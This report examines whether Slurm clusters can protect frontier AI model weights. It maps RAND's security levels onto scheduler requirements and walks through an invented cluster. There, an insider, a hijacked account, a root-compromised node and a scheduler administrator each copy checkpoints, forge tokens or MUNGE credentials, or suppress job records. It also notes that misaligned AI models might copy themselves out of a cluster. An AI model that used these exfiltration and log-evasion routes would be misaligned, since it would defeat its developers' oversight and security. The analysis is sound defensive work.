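# Whether HPC batch schedulers can protect frontier model weights

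## How batch schedulers decide whom to trust

A batch scheduler is software that queues users' jobs and starts them on a cluster, a group of computers that work together over a fast network. Research centres have shared expensive machines this way for decades. Slurm, an open-source scheduler that began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is one of the best known. Companies that train large AI models now use Slurm or similar schedulers.

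Training a model produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. During training, the job also writes checkpoints at intervals so that the run can restart after a crash. Each checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). A training cluster therefore holds several copies of the weights, and researchers' jobs read and write them constantly.

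Whether a batch scheduler can protect the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) depends on whom it has to stop. Outsiders must first get past the login. Users who already have access to an account are harder to stop: an insider (a person who misuses legitimate access), a stranger who controls a compromised account, or an AI agent acting under a researcher's name. The scheduler cannot distinguish their jobs from a researcher's legitimate ones.

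Users need protection from one another, so that one person's job cannot read or kill another's, and the weights need protection from the people who are entitled to use them. Slurm's design provides some of the first kind of protection but very little of the second.

### The machines and their zones

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a cluster into four zones. The access zone holds the login nodes, where users get a command line, prepare files and submit jobs. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. The high-performance computing zone holds the compute nodes, from a handful to tens of thousands, which run the jobs. Nodes for AI work have graphics processors (GPUs), so the weights are in this zone's memory during training.

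Checkpoints go to the data storage zone, whose filesystems often hold petabytes. Login nodes and compute nodes both "mount" these filesystems, which means that each machine shows the shared directories as if they were local. A file that a job writes on one node is therefore available on all the others. The management zone runs the scheduler, the identity service, the configuration system and the logs. Ordinary users cannot log in to it; they reach the scheduler through a few commands or a programming interface. Most of the control plane, the services that decide which jobs run where and under whose identity, runs in this zone, but one important piece runs on every compute node.

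Guo and colleagues explain that on most such filesystems, the operating system of the node that mounts the storage enforces the access rules. The storage servers largely rely on the node to identify the user making a request. A rogue machine that mounted the filesystem would therefore have complete control of all the data on it, including any model weights. For this reason, Guo and colleagues advise against mounting these filesystems outside the cluster's security boundary.

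### One job, from login to exit

Suppose a researcher wants to resume a training run from last night's checkpoint. After she logs in to a login node, Linux identifies her by her numeric user ID (say 5012) and the IDs of the groups she belongs to. Every file has an owner ID, a group ID and permission bits that set who may read, write or execute it. User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator account, which ordinary file permissions do not restrict. The researcher writes a job script, which is a short text file of commands, specifies how many nodes she needs and for how long, and submits the script.

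The scheduler now has to verify that the request really comes from user 5012. By default, Slurm relies on a program called MUNGE and a secret key that every node in the cluster holds. *SLURM Operation and Services* (Yoo, Jette and Grondona, 2003) describes how a MUNGE daemon (a program that runs permanently in the background) with root privileges checks which user is calling and issues an encrypted credential containing the user ID, group ID, a timestamp and a lifetime. The MUNGE daemon on the receiving machine validates the credential and returns both IDs. Since version 23.11, Slurm has also offered its own mechanism, which also needs a shared key file. Anyone who can read the key can therefore pass for any user. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, warns that people who submit jobs from workstations where they have root could read the keys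 and run jobs on the cluster as root.

The request goes to slurmctld, the controller daemon in the management zone. *SLURM*, a companion design paper by Jette and Grondona, gives an example in which a user submits a script for two nodes. The controller first checks whether the job could ever run, and returns an error if, for example, the job requests a group of nodes that does not exist. Otherwise, the controller assigns the job a number and places it in a queue ordered by priority. When the job's turn comes and two nodes are free, the controller allocates them and sends the script to the first one, along with the user's working directory and environment variables. The controller does not need root for any of this, and SchedMD recommends running it under a separate service account.

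Slurmd, the daemon on each compute node, does need root because it starts jobs for other users, as Yoo, Jette and Grondona explain in the *SLURM Architecture* section of their paper. An ordinary process cannot simply take on another user's ID, so the program that launches everyone's jobs needs the privilege to run as any user. If the site has configured a preparatory program, slurmd runs that first, as root. It then switches to user ID 5012 and executes her script. More than twenty years after the paper, SchedMD still lists the same requirement.

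To start processes on all of its nodes, a training script calls Slurm again from inside the job. The controller returns a job step credential signed with its private key, and the slurmd on each node checks the signature before starting anything. In the 2003 design, the credential contains the user ID, the job and step numbers, the list of nodes and a lifetime. These fields specify where the user may start processes and until when. The credential doesn't describe the program that will run or the files it will open.

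The training program then opens the checkpoint without involving Slurm. The Linux kernel on the compute node checks her user ID and groups against the file's permission bits and returns the data because her project group has read access. It would return the same data to any other program running under her user ID, including a one-line script that copied the checkpoint into another directory. When her batch script ends, slurmd runs a clean-up program as root and the nodes go back to the pool.

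### What the design takes for granted

That sequence is safe only if everyone with root on any node is trustworthy. Every node has the shared key, and every compute node runs slurmd with full privileges and enforces permissions on the cluster's shared storage. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. They add that file permissions and the operating system's checks are often the only boundaries between users. A bug that lets an ordinary user become root is therefore more dangerous on a cluster than on a single server.

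User IDs also have to mean the same thing on every node. If 5012 is one person on the login node and another on a compute node, the job runs with the wrong person's rights. SchedMD requires uniform user and group numbers across the cluster, and Jette and Grondona's list of design characteristics includes the underlying premise that the whole cluster lies within a single administrative domain with a common user base. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes an option for clusters without consistent IDs, but it concerns Slurm's own authentication. A filesystem that compares numeric IDs still needs them to match across nodes.

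Slurm largely trusts its account holders. Yoo, Jette and Grondona call its security model simple: any user may submit jobs, cancel their own, and view the system's configuration and state, but only privileged users may change the configuration or cancel other people's jobs. Jette and Grondona did not assume a physically secure network, and the credentials are meant to keep one user from posing as another. But the defaults do little to separate users. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) points out that people on a shared cluster can normally see one another's processes and, with most schedulers, one another's queued and running jobs. Slurm by itself also does not stop a user from logging in to a compute node that is running someone else's job. Sites that want that restriction have to install a separate module.

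The cooperative-user model is the assumption that people with accounts on a cluster will not attack it or one another, so defences are mainly at the login.

This trust extends to code, so a user may run any program she can write, compile or download without anyone approving it first. Slurm can restrict who uses which machines. Administrators divide the nodes into partitions and can limit a partition to members of certain groups. The 2003 design also includes a partition to which only privileged users may submit jobs, on behalf of any user. Jette and Grondona intended it to give an external scheduler exclusive control of some nodes by preventing ordinary users from submitting jobs to them directly, rather than to have a reviewer approve researchers' jobs.

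### Why research centres accepted this

*SLURM* (Jette and Auble, 2010), a presentation to a meeting of Slurm users, recounts that Livermore began an open-source strategy for high-performance computing in late 2001 and found that it lacked a parallel filesystem and a resource manager. The primary goals for the resource manager were portability and scale, beyond 10,000 nodes and 100,000 processors. Within a year, *SLURM* (Jette, Dunlap and colleagues, 2002) described a first design for Linux clusters of thousands of nodes. Jette and Grondona listed security among its characteristics, but this meant using cryptography to establish which user or service sent a message, not restricting what an authenticated user did with the machine.

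Prout and colleagues, who run the supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, consider the greatest difference between a research cluster and an office network to be that every cluster user is a software developer, though for most of them software is not their main expertise. Much of what they run is buggy early prototype code. Guo and colleagues likewise describe users who regularly modify and recompile their programs to gain speed, fix faults or keep up with changes in the underlying software. Requiring someone to review each version before it runs would stop much of that work. Even the Lincoln team, which has spent two decades tightening security on its clusters, does not propose such a rule. It considered improving the users' code but judged that unattainable, partly because university systems get a new class of students every autumn. Its controls separate users from one another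 and let them run what they like.

Concern for performance also discouraged security controls. Prout and colleagues note that a few extra milliseconds are trivial on a web page, but the same delay on a direct transfer between the memories of two nodes can significantly slow a parallel job. They put the performance loss from the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware vulnerabilities, at 15 to 40 per cent, which some industries refused to accept. Cluster operators have at times avoided defence in depth because each additional control over the same activity adds its own overhead. Some of the speed also comes from skipping the usual checks. Guo and colleagues observe that direct memory access between nodes may bypass the kernel and therefore its protections.

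Research clusters also need to support file sharing, because their users often come from several organisations and work on joint projects. A Unix group can give all its members read access to a project directory, at no cost and without special software. When a team uses such a group to train a model, every member, and every program a member starts, can read the checkpoint.

*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker et al., 2026) describes a Slurm cluster for humanities researchers, with its main computing site in Graz, Austria, and a staff of about 1.5 full-time equivalents. Jobs can run inside a container, which packages a program with its libraries and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Containers are optional for jobs submitted from the command line, and a job that names none runs directly on the host. The team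 calls this "acceptable on a semi-trusted research cluster".

The same team is careful elsewhere. It rejected Docker, a popular container system, for user jobs because Docker's daemon is equivalent to root on the node. To add a member, grant command-line access or change a storage quota, someone has to file a request, and the system records an approver and a reason before a separate program makes the change. The team does not list job submission among these changes. People approve the account and its privileges, and that approval then lets the account holder run code.

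The judgement looks sound for that cluster. The models it keeps loaded are open-weight, so their developers have already published the weights and there is little point in stealing a copy. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues serve the weights from shared network storage because it turned out to be faster. A 140 GB model loads in about 5 seconds (roughly 28 GB per second), against about 20 seconds from a compute node's own disks. A company with private weights would want the same speed, but a copying script could then read a checkpoint from its storage as readily as a training run could.

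Like the Lincoln Laboratory's users, researchers at a frontier developer change their code constantly, need fast machines, and work from common checkpoints, so most of the reasons for the cooperative-user model still apply to them. Prout and colleagues already argue that some of the old trade-offs are no longer acceptable on research clusters, where more people now share the machines and concern about insiders has grown. The cooperative-user model leaves less room for error when the weights are private, because a single account with read access to the checkpoint is enough to leak it.

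## Setting the security requirements for a training run

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the best-known scale for deciding which attackers a developer's defences must stop. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The others were six national security officials, six specialists from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff, and breaking in with weapons.

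RAND's researchers also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their money, expertise, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. For each class and attack method, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND treated a method as feasible for any class that scored above 1. The researchers then put the matching defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method, and adjusted the results over several rounds of consultation.

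The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the figures as a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, so the level that introduces insiders is better supported than the top two.

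### Where insiders enter the scale

SL1 should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, meaning attacks that take moderate effort or have no particular target. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The cooperative-user model fits SL2 fairly well. RAND asks for hardware security keys at login and a record of every sensitive interaction, but it allows the whole development team to have access to the weights. A Slurm cluster with a strong login and a project group for the training team nearly meets these requirements. Another SL2 measure is harder to meet because it forbids copying the weights so that they become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", and any member of the project group can do that with one command. RAND accepts regular searches for stray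 copies instead of a mechanism that prevents them, and a cluster's administrators could run these searches.

SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND groups insiders with outside organisations because defending against either costs about the same. It also points out that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who have taken over an employee's account or laptop. A compromised account is therefore an SL3 problem too, as is an AI agent that runs under a researcher's name. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argues that developers should treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat.

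Several SL3 measures affect a scheduler directly. Authorised users may reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, so nobody can have direct read access. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and there must be no way to force a change through. The organisation also needs two independent security layers, and RAND requires each layer to hold even if all the others have failed completely. Reviewers test each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the system.

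An ordinary cluster has fewer layers by this definition than it has controls. Linux file permissions, the checks that slurmd makes before it starts a job, and a log on the compute node all fail together if someone becomes root on that node. Requiring a hardware key at login adds a separate layer against strangers, but it doesn't stop insiders, who already have keys.

SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 a year. At this level RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It calls for confidential computing, in which the processor shields data while a program uses it, and for hardware that limits how much data can leave. The number of independent layers rises to four.

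SL5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. SL5 requires eight independent layers and, except for weights in production use, a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products and practices.

These requirements fit training poorly. RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture partly because most uses of a model do not need flexible read access to the full weights, but a training run must read and write whole checkpoints. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally), fail the SL3 test because they provide full access. RAND's later design, *Highly Secure Inference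 Data Centers*, aims at SL5 but covers running trained models rather than training them. Its operational constraints include fixed software, which would be hard to reconcile with researchers constantly changing their training code.

### Six requirements for the cluster

RAND wrote its measures for a whole company, so they include guards, background checks and paper shredders. The six requirements below condense the measures that a batch scheduler can support or undermine. The selection and wording are this report's, and some requirements follow RAND's text more closely than others.

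| Requirement | What must hold | RAND measures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy limit | No single account, human or machine, can take a full copy of the weights. | SL3: no direct read access; several people approve each full copy |
| 2. Approved code | Only reviewed and signed code runs where the weights are readable. | SL3: two people approve changes to sensitive code. SL4: confidential computing runs only audited, signed code |
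| 3. Second approver | Sensitive actions need the consent of two people. | SL3: multiparty authorization and security review |
| 4. Node containment | Root on one compute node does not give control of other nodes or other identities. | SL3: dedicated machines for weights; two independent layers |
| 5. Outbound limit | Equipment that users and administrators cannot alter caps and watches the data leaving the cluster. | SL3: monitoring for unusual traffic. SL4: hardware limits on total output |
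| 6. Independent log | Records of access stay beyond the reach of the people and machines they describe. | SL2: records that nobody can edit. SL4: hardware protection for logs |

The copy limit covers machine accounts because a backup service or an AI agent can copy a checkpoint as easily as a person can. The limit still allows full copies, which a developer needs when it opens a new data centre. RAND's SL3 procedure for that case requires several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

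Of these requirements, node containment is the furthest from RAND's text. It comes from applying the rule about independent layers to a cluster. If root access on one compute node gives root access across the cluster, a single bug can defeat several layers at once. Node containment also does the most to protect users from one another. The copy limit, approved code and the second approver mainly protect the weights from people entitled to use them.

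Requiring approved code is stricter than SL3 demands. At that level, RAND would let authorised researchers run any code on the weights, provided the environment limits total output to, for example, less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. A developer aiming only at SL3 could therefore relax requirement 2 if requirement 5 held firmly. But the weights' security would then depend on the output limit, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful for prevention and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. A developer that keeps both requirements still has the restriction on code if the output limit proves ineffective.

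RAND suggests that at SL4 the total output across all connections should stay below perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, though it says the threshold needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, this comes to 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. But a thief doesn't need the full terabyte, because versions compressed to 4 bits per weight still perform decently, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. In its guidance on SL3 limits, RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the size in memory.

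With that assumption, the thief needs only 100 GB and could take it in two years under a limit of 50 GB a year. Applying the 5 per cent to the effective size gives a limit of 5 GB a year, or about 14 megabytes a day. RAND allows the protected area to be an entire data centre, so nodes inside it can exchange data at full speed and the limit applies only at the boundary. The limit would be very restrictive if it applied to each researcher's screen.

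The requirements for the independent log get stricter at higher security levels. SL1 calls for a record of which account accessed the weights and when. SL2 adds storage that accepts new entries but no edits. SL4 protects the records with hardware, for example a one-way link to a separate network, so that even a cluster administrator cannot change them. A company worried about its own administrators needs the SL4 version, because someone with root access may be able to stop or alter a log protected only by software.

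### How many people may have access

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code under an output limit, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 copy the weights. One of the sharpest disagreements among the experts was over how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others considered such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not say how many experts took each side.

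The number of people with access might matter because each person adds some risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ for *n* people, which is about 10 per cent for 20 people and 39 per cent for 100.

The calculation assumes that one person with access can take the weights, and the dispute is mainly about this assumption. RAND proposes restricting what people can do with their access, so that a larger group can work with the weights without each member being able to copy them. On a standard Slurm cluster, anyone who can read a checkpoint can copy it, so the experts who wanted to drastically reduce the number of people with access have the better argument, at least until the cluster meets the copy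 limit.

The number of accounts still matters after that. RAND gives the example of a monthly output quota of 1 GB per researcher, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. Extracting 100 GB through a single account would take more than eight years, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could finish in two months, unless someone noticed. Without node containment, an attacker might gain many of those accounts from one machine.

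### Two overlays for different attackers

Two recent documents turn security goals into controls that an organisation can check one by one. Both are overlays on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. An overlay adds guidance or specific settings to the catalogue for one kind of system.

Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) wrote SP 800-234, the overlay for high-performance computing, and NIST published the final version in May 2026. They started from the moderate baseline, the middle of NIST's three standard sets of security controls, and tailored 60 controls for clusters. The 17 authors come mostly from government agencies, national laboratories and universities, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. Two of them, Prout and Reuther, also worked on the user separation controls at Lincoln Laboratory.

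The abstract mentions safeguarding AI models as one reason to secure these machines, but it doesn't specify an adversary. It describes the guidance as practical, mindful of performance, easy to adopt and open to additions for specific needs. A frontier developer would need to add a good deal, because for SL4 RAND asks for controls in line with FedRAMP High. That is the strictest tier of a US government programme for cloud services, and it goes well beyond a moderate baseline.

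The other overlay, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), starts from the strongest attacker on RAND's scale. This attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. It may work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

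Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating its AI research. They count misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster. Many defences against states would help against such models too, but the draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI.

Its rules would change a Slurm cluster considerably. Systems that read the weights would sit in weight enclaves, isolated sections of a network that has no outside connection. Only tested and signed code could run there, and two people would have to authorise critical operations on the weights. A physical bandwidth limit would cap how much data could leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding environments inside the enclaves. Researchers routinely open sessions on compute nodes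 to debug failing runs, and doing so in an enclave would break that rule. Researchers and AI agents could still try out code that had not passed full human review, but only outside the enclaves.

These rules support the copy limit, approved code, the second approver and the outbound limit, at a much higher level of protection than most research centres would consider. But the draft is only version 0.1, dated March 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it significantly. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. They have not settled whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Their bandwidth limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need, and they say a developer would need other controls if this were false.

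A developer could combine the two overlays, using SP 800-234 as a starting point for the whole cluster and the stricter rules from the SL5 draft for the machines that hold the weights. Applying only SP 800-234 would give it a better-run cluster but no assurance against an authorised user who copies a checkpoint.

### What developers commit to

Frontier developers publish voluntary safety frameworks, which match safeguards to a model's capabilities. In 2024 RAND observed that these frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. RAND offered its own levels as a rough blueprint.

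Thiergart noted in May 2025 that developers' actual levels of protection were not publicly stated. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This is one person's impression, more than a year old, and she helps lead the task force that wants developers to go further. If it was right, most developers were then at the point on the scale where insider threats start to matter.

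She also mentioned that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. Under RAND's scheme, this alone would put a developer below SL2, which requires weights to stay only on servers.

Some developers have helped work out what SL5 would involve, but taking part commits them to very little. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among their contributors. They also note that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the draft. The task force aims to give developers the option of SL5, which they could activate within six months of choosing to.

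A developer's claim to have reached a particular security level also needs checking, because RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two companies could both claim SL3 and mean different things by it. One quick test of a training cluster is to log in as an ordinary member of the research team and try to open a current checkpoint file. If the file opens, the cluster does not meet RAND's SL3 benchmark, whatever other controls the company has.

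## Tracing what one account can reach on a standard cluster

On a standard Slurm cluster, an ordinary member of the research team can open the current checkpoint. How the developer has set up the cluster determines what a thief can do from there and how other attackers compare with that member. The example below and all its numbers are invented.

### An example cluster

An AI developer runs 1,000 compute nodes under Slurm and uses them to train a model with one trillion parameters. Of the 200 employees with accounts, 40 belong to the project group that owns the checkpoints. Whoever submits a training job owns the files it writes. The owner can read and change them, the rest of the group can read them, and the other 160 account holders can do neither.

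Every login node and compute node mounts the filesystem that holds the checkpoints. Only the login nodes can connect to outside networks. A firewall restricts incoming connections but doesn't limit how much data can leave.

The developer has left most of Slurm's settings at their defaults. The defaults in the table come from the September 2025 version of SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual page for Slurm's main configuration file. Garey (2026) announced version 26.05 and updated documentation in May 2026, so a real site should check the page for the version it runs.

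| Setting | Slurm's default | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication between machines | MUNGE | Default |
| Account that runs slurmd on each compute node | root | Default |
| Account that runs the controller | root, although SchedMD recommends another | A separate account |
| Groups that may use a partition | All | Default |
| Jobs submitted by root | Allowed | Default |
| Details of other people's jobs | Visible to every user | Default |
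| Records of past jobs | None | A database in the management zone |
| JSON Web Tokens | Off | On |

A JSON Web Token is a short signed message that a program can present to Slurm as proof of a user's identity. The developer has enabled these tokens so that other software, including AI agents, can submit jobs through Slurm's web interface. The developer also lets compute nodes fetch their configuration file from the controller, so it doesn't have to maintain a copy on each of 1,000 machines.

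### How large the checkpoints are

Training programs commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. One trillion parameters therefore take up 2 TB, and those 2 TB are all anyone needs to run the model.

A full checkpoint is larger because it has to let training resume exactly where it stopped. Individual updates are often too small to register in a 16-bit number, so the program also keeps a "master" copy of the weights at four bytes per parameter. Adam, a widely used optimizer, adds two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, usually at four bytes each. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB. The checkpoint omits the gradients because the program computes new ones at every step. Some programs save only the master copy of the weights and recreate the two-byte version when they load it, which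 reduces the checkpoint to 12 TB.

A thief needs only the weights, which take up 2 TB of the 14 TB. The cluster's own processors could compress them to 4 bits each, or 500 GB in total, before anything left the building. RAND advises assuming an effective size of at most a tenth of the size in memory, which here is 200 GB.

### An insider in the project group

Suppose one of the 40 members decides to steal the weights. She can already read every checkpoint in the project directory without using Slurm. The login node mounts the same filesystem and has an outside connection, so she can send the files from there to a machine she controls. The transfer time depends on the connection.

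She can also copy the weights with a job, for example to compress them first. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* confirms that a queued job has all of its submitter's Linux permissions. The training job needs those permissions to read the checkpoint, and her copying script has them too.

She therefore exploits no flaw. Slurm correctly identifies her and starts her job, and the kernel correctly applies the file permissions. Someone outside the group would need to find a bug. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* describes one in Slurm's tool for sending files to compute nodes, which let a user alter the list of groups attached to a transfer and write a file to a path normally closed to them. That bug concerned writing files, not reading them, and an update fixes it. No update to Slurm would stop the insider, because she uses the access she needs for her work.

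The job records would do little to expose her. Slurm's database shows who ran a job, when and on which nodes, but SchedMD makes storing the batch script optional. Slurm can also measure filesystem traffic, but it doesn't do so by default, and it records volumes rather than file names. The volume wouldn't look unusual, because a normal restart reads up to 14 TB from the checkpoint, seven times as much as she needs. If she copies the files directly from the login node, there is no job for Slurm to record.

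### A stranger with a member's account

A stranger who takes over a member's account can access the same files as the member and move them off the cluster by the same route. So can an AI agent running under a researcher's user ID, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The stranger may not know where the checkpoints are, but Slurm by default lets every user see other people's jobs. Prout and colleagues list the working directory and the command among the details that a job can reveal. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends a setting that hides this information, but administrators have to add it to two configuration files, and nobody has done so on the example cluster. The setting would slow the stranger down, though the member's own files and command history might still reveal the location.

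Some of this access can outlast the stranger's login session. By default, any user can ask Slurm for a token in their own name. The token lasts half an hour unless the user requests a different lifetime, though administrators can set a maximum or stop users from creating tokens. SchedMD notes that the system that authenticated a request plays no further part once the job is in the queue. A job submitted before the token expires can therefore start hours later and still run as the member.

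The developer therefore has to change the member's password, cancel her queued and running jobs, and revoke any other credentials the stranger has obtained. Removing her from the project group would not take the group's access away from a program already running, because Linux normally sets a process's group memberships when the process starts.

Confining an intruder to one machine would help less on a cluster than in an office, because a single login node can already read the whole checkpoint and send it out. Bisbal (2020), a software engineer at Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, compared two ways of moving between machines over SSH, the standard remote login program. He argued that a compromised account does damage on only one system if users must prove their identity to each machine, but is compromised on every system if the machines accept one another's logins. That difference matters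 for many attacks, but not much for stealing a checkpoint that the first machine can already read.

### Root on one compute node

The third attacker is one of the 160 employees outside the project group. He has used a bug in Linux to become root on the compute node where his job is running.

The node's own memory may contain little of the model. If the training program divides its 14 TB evenly among 1,000 nodes, each holds 14 GB, including 2 GB of two-byte weights, a thousandth of the model. Programs that keep several copies of the model in memory would leave more on each node. Some training methods also pass every layer through every node, one after another, so an attacker who kept reading one node's memory could collect the whole model.

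The shared filesystem is an easier source, because its servers usually rely on the node to identify the user. An administrator can configure some servers to refuse requests from root, but root can switch to a project member's user ID before opening the file. To stop this, the storage must require separate proof of identity, such as a ticket from Kerberos, a network authentication system. Even then, root could probably use the ticket of any member whose job was running on the same node.

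The attacker can also read the MUNGE key, since SchedMD tells sites to put the same key on every compute node. With a copy, he can create valid credentials for any of the 200 users, or for root. Slurm accepts jobs from root by default, so he could use a root credential to run commands as root on other nodes. Blocking root's jobs would prevent this, but he could still submit jobs as a member of the project group.

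A thief who can read the key another way doesn't need root. In February 2026, Wickberg warned in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* that a flaw in the MUNGE daemon could expose the key. Wickberg, who directs system software for Slurm at NVIDIA, told sites to treat the flaw as seriously as one that lets a local user become root. He recommended installing the fix promptly and did not recommend replacing the key at sites that did so. He added that a MUNGE key can't be replaced safely while the cluster is running. On the example cluster, a developer who suspected that the key had been stolen would have to choose between stopping the training run and continuing with a key that someone else might hold.

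The compute node has no outside connection, but the attacker can write his copy of the weights to his own directory on the shared filesystem, log in to a login node with his own account, and send it from there.

### A scheduler administrator

The fourth attacker manages Slurm. She can use the account that runs the controller and edit the controller's configuration files, but she isn't in the project group and has no root password for the compute nodes. Formally, she has no access to the weights.

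Someone with access to the controller's account can create a token for any user. One way to reach the weights is to issue a token in a project member's name and submit a job that reads the checkpoint. The job records will then name the member instead of the person who submitted the job. SchedMD describes the ability to create tokens as "the power of root on a cluster" and advises sites to decide carefully whom to trust with it.

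Turning tokens off would leave the other route open. The compute nodes fetch their configuration from the controller, along with the scripts that slurmd runs as root before and after each job. Any command the administrator adds to one of these scripts will run as root on every node that starts a job. Running the controller under a separate account limits the damage from a bug in the controller, but it does not restrict an administrator who controls what the compute nodes execute.

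She can also hide much of this. Slurm has an option that stops it from recording jobs, and HPC Wiki describes others that delete old job records on a schedule. Sites use scheduled deletion to protect their users' privacy, but an administrator can use the same settings to remove evidence.

The group of people with such powers may be larger than the developer intends. Slurm also has coordinators, who manage accounts for a project, and operators, who have some administrative rights. In 2025 Wickberg announced that Slurm 24.11.5 and two other releases fixed a mistake that let a coordinator promote a user to Administrator. The following year, Wickberg reported that version 26.05.4 fixed a flaw that let an operator alter Administrator accounts. Until a site installs these updates, it has to trust its coordinators and operators almost as much as its administrators.

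Slurm can also be configured to trust tokens signed by an outside identity service, such as a company's login service. Anyone who controls a trusted signing key can create a token for any user, and so could submit a job as a member of the project group without having an account on the cluster's management machines.

### The four attackers and the six requirements

| Requirement | Insider in the group | Stranger with a member's account | Root on one node | Scheduler administrator |
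|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy limit | Fails: she can read every checkpoint | Fails: same access | Fails: he can take a member's user ID | Fails: she can submit a job as a member |
| 2. Approved code | Fails: she can run any program | Fails: same access | Fails: he can run any program as root | Fails: she can add commands that run as root |
| 3. Second approver | Fails: nobody reviews her copy | Fails: nobody reviews the copy | Fails: nobody reviews his copy | Fails: she can issue tokens and change settings alone |
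| 4. Node containment | Not tested: she has no root access | Not tested: the stranger has no root access | Fails: the shared key works on every node | Fails: her commands reach every node |
| 5. Outbound limit | Fails: login nodes have no cap | Fails: same route | Fails: he can use shared storage and a login node | Fails: she can use the same route |
| 6. Independent log | Partly met: she can't edit job records, but they omit file reads | Partly met: same records, under the member's name | Fails: he can alter the node's logs | Fails: she can stop job records |

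The table describes this configuration, and a careful site could improve several entries without replacing Slurm. Installing updates promptly and protecting the key better would make the attack from one node harder. Stronger logins would keep out many strangers, and splitting the administrator's powers between two people would help with the last column. The insider could still copy the checkpoint after all of these changes. To stop her, the developer has to change how training jobs access the weights.

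### Whether file permissions solve the problem

An administrator might reply that if too many people can read the checkpoints, the developer should use Linux's existing file permissions to restrict access.

Permissions do help, because only 40 of the example cluster's 200 accounts can open the files directly. Under the earlier illustrative assumption of a 0.5 per cent chance per person per year of a theft or a lost account, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 63 per cent for 200 people and 18 per cent for 40. Careful control of the group's membership would also help. At Lincoln Laboratory, Prout and colleagues assign each project group one or more "data stewards", usually project leaders, who approve every addition and removal.

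The remaining 18 per cent comes from people the permissions are meant to let in. Members of the training team need to restart runs after crashes, test checkpoints and investigate faults, and a job on this cluster can read the model files only if its user can. Making the files read-only for the group doesn't help, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Cutting the group to five people would reduce the chance to about 2.5 per cent, but each of the five could still take the whole model, and the other 35 would have to ask them to run their jobs.

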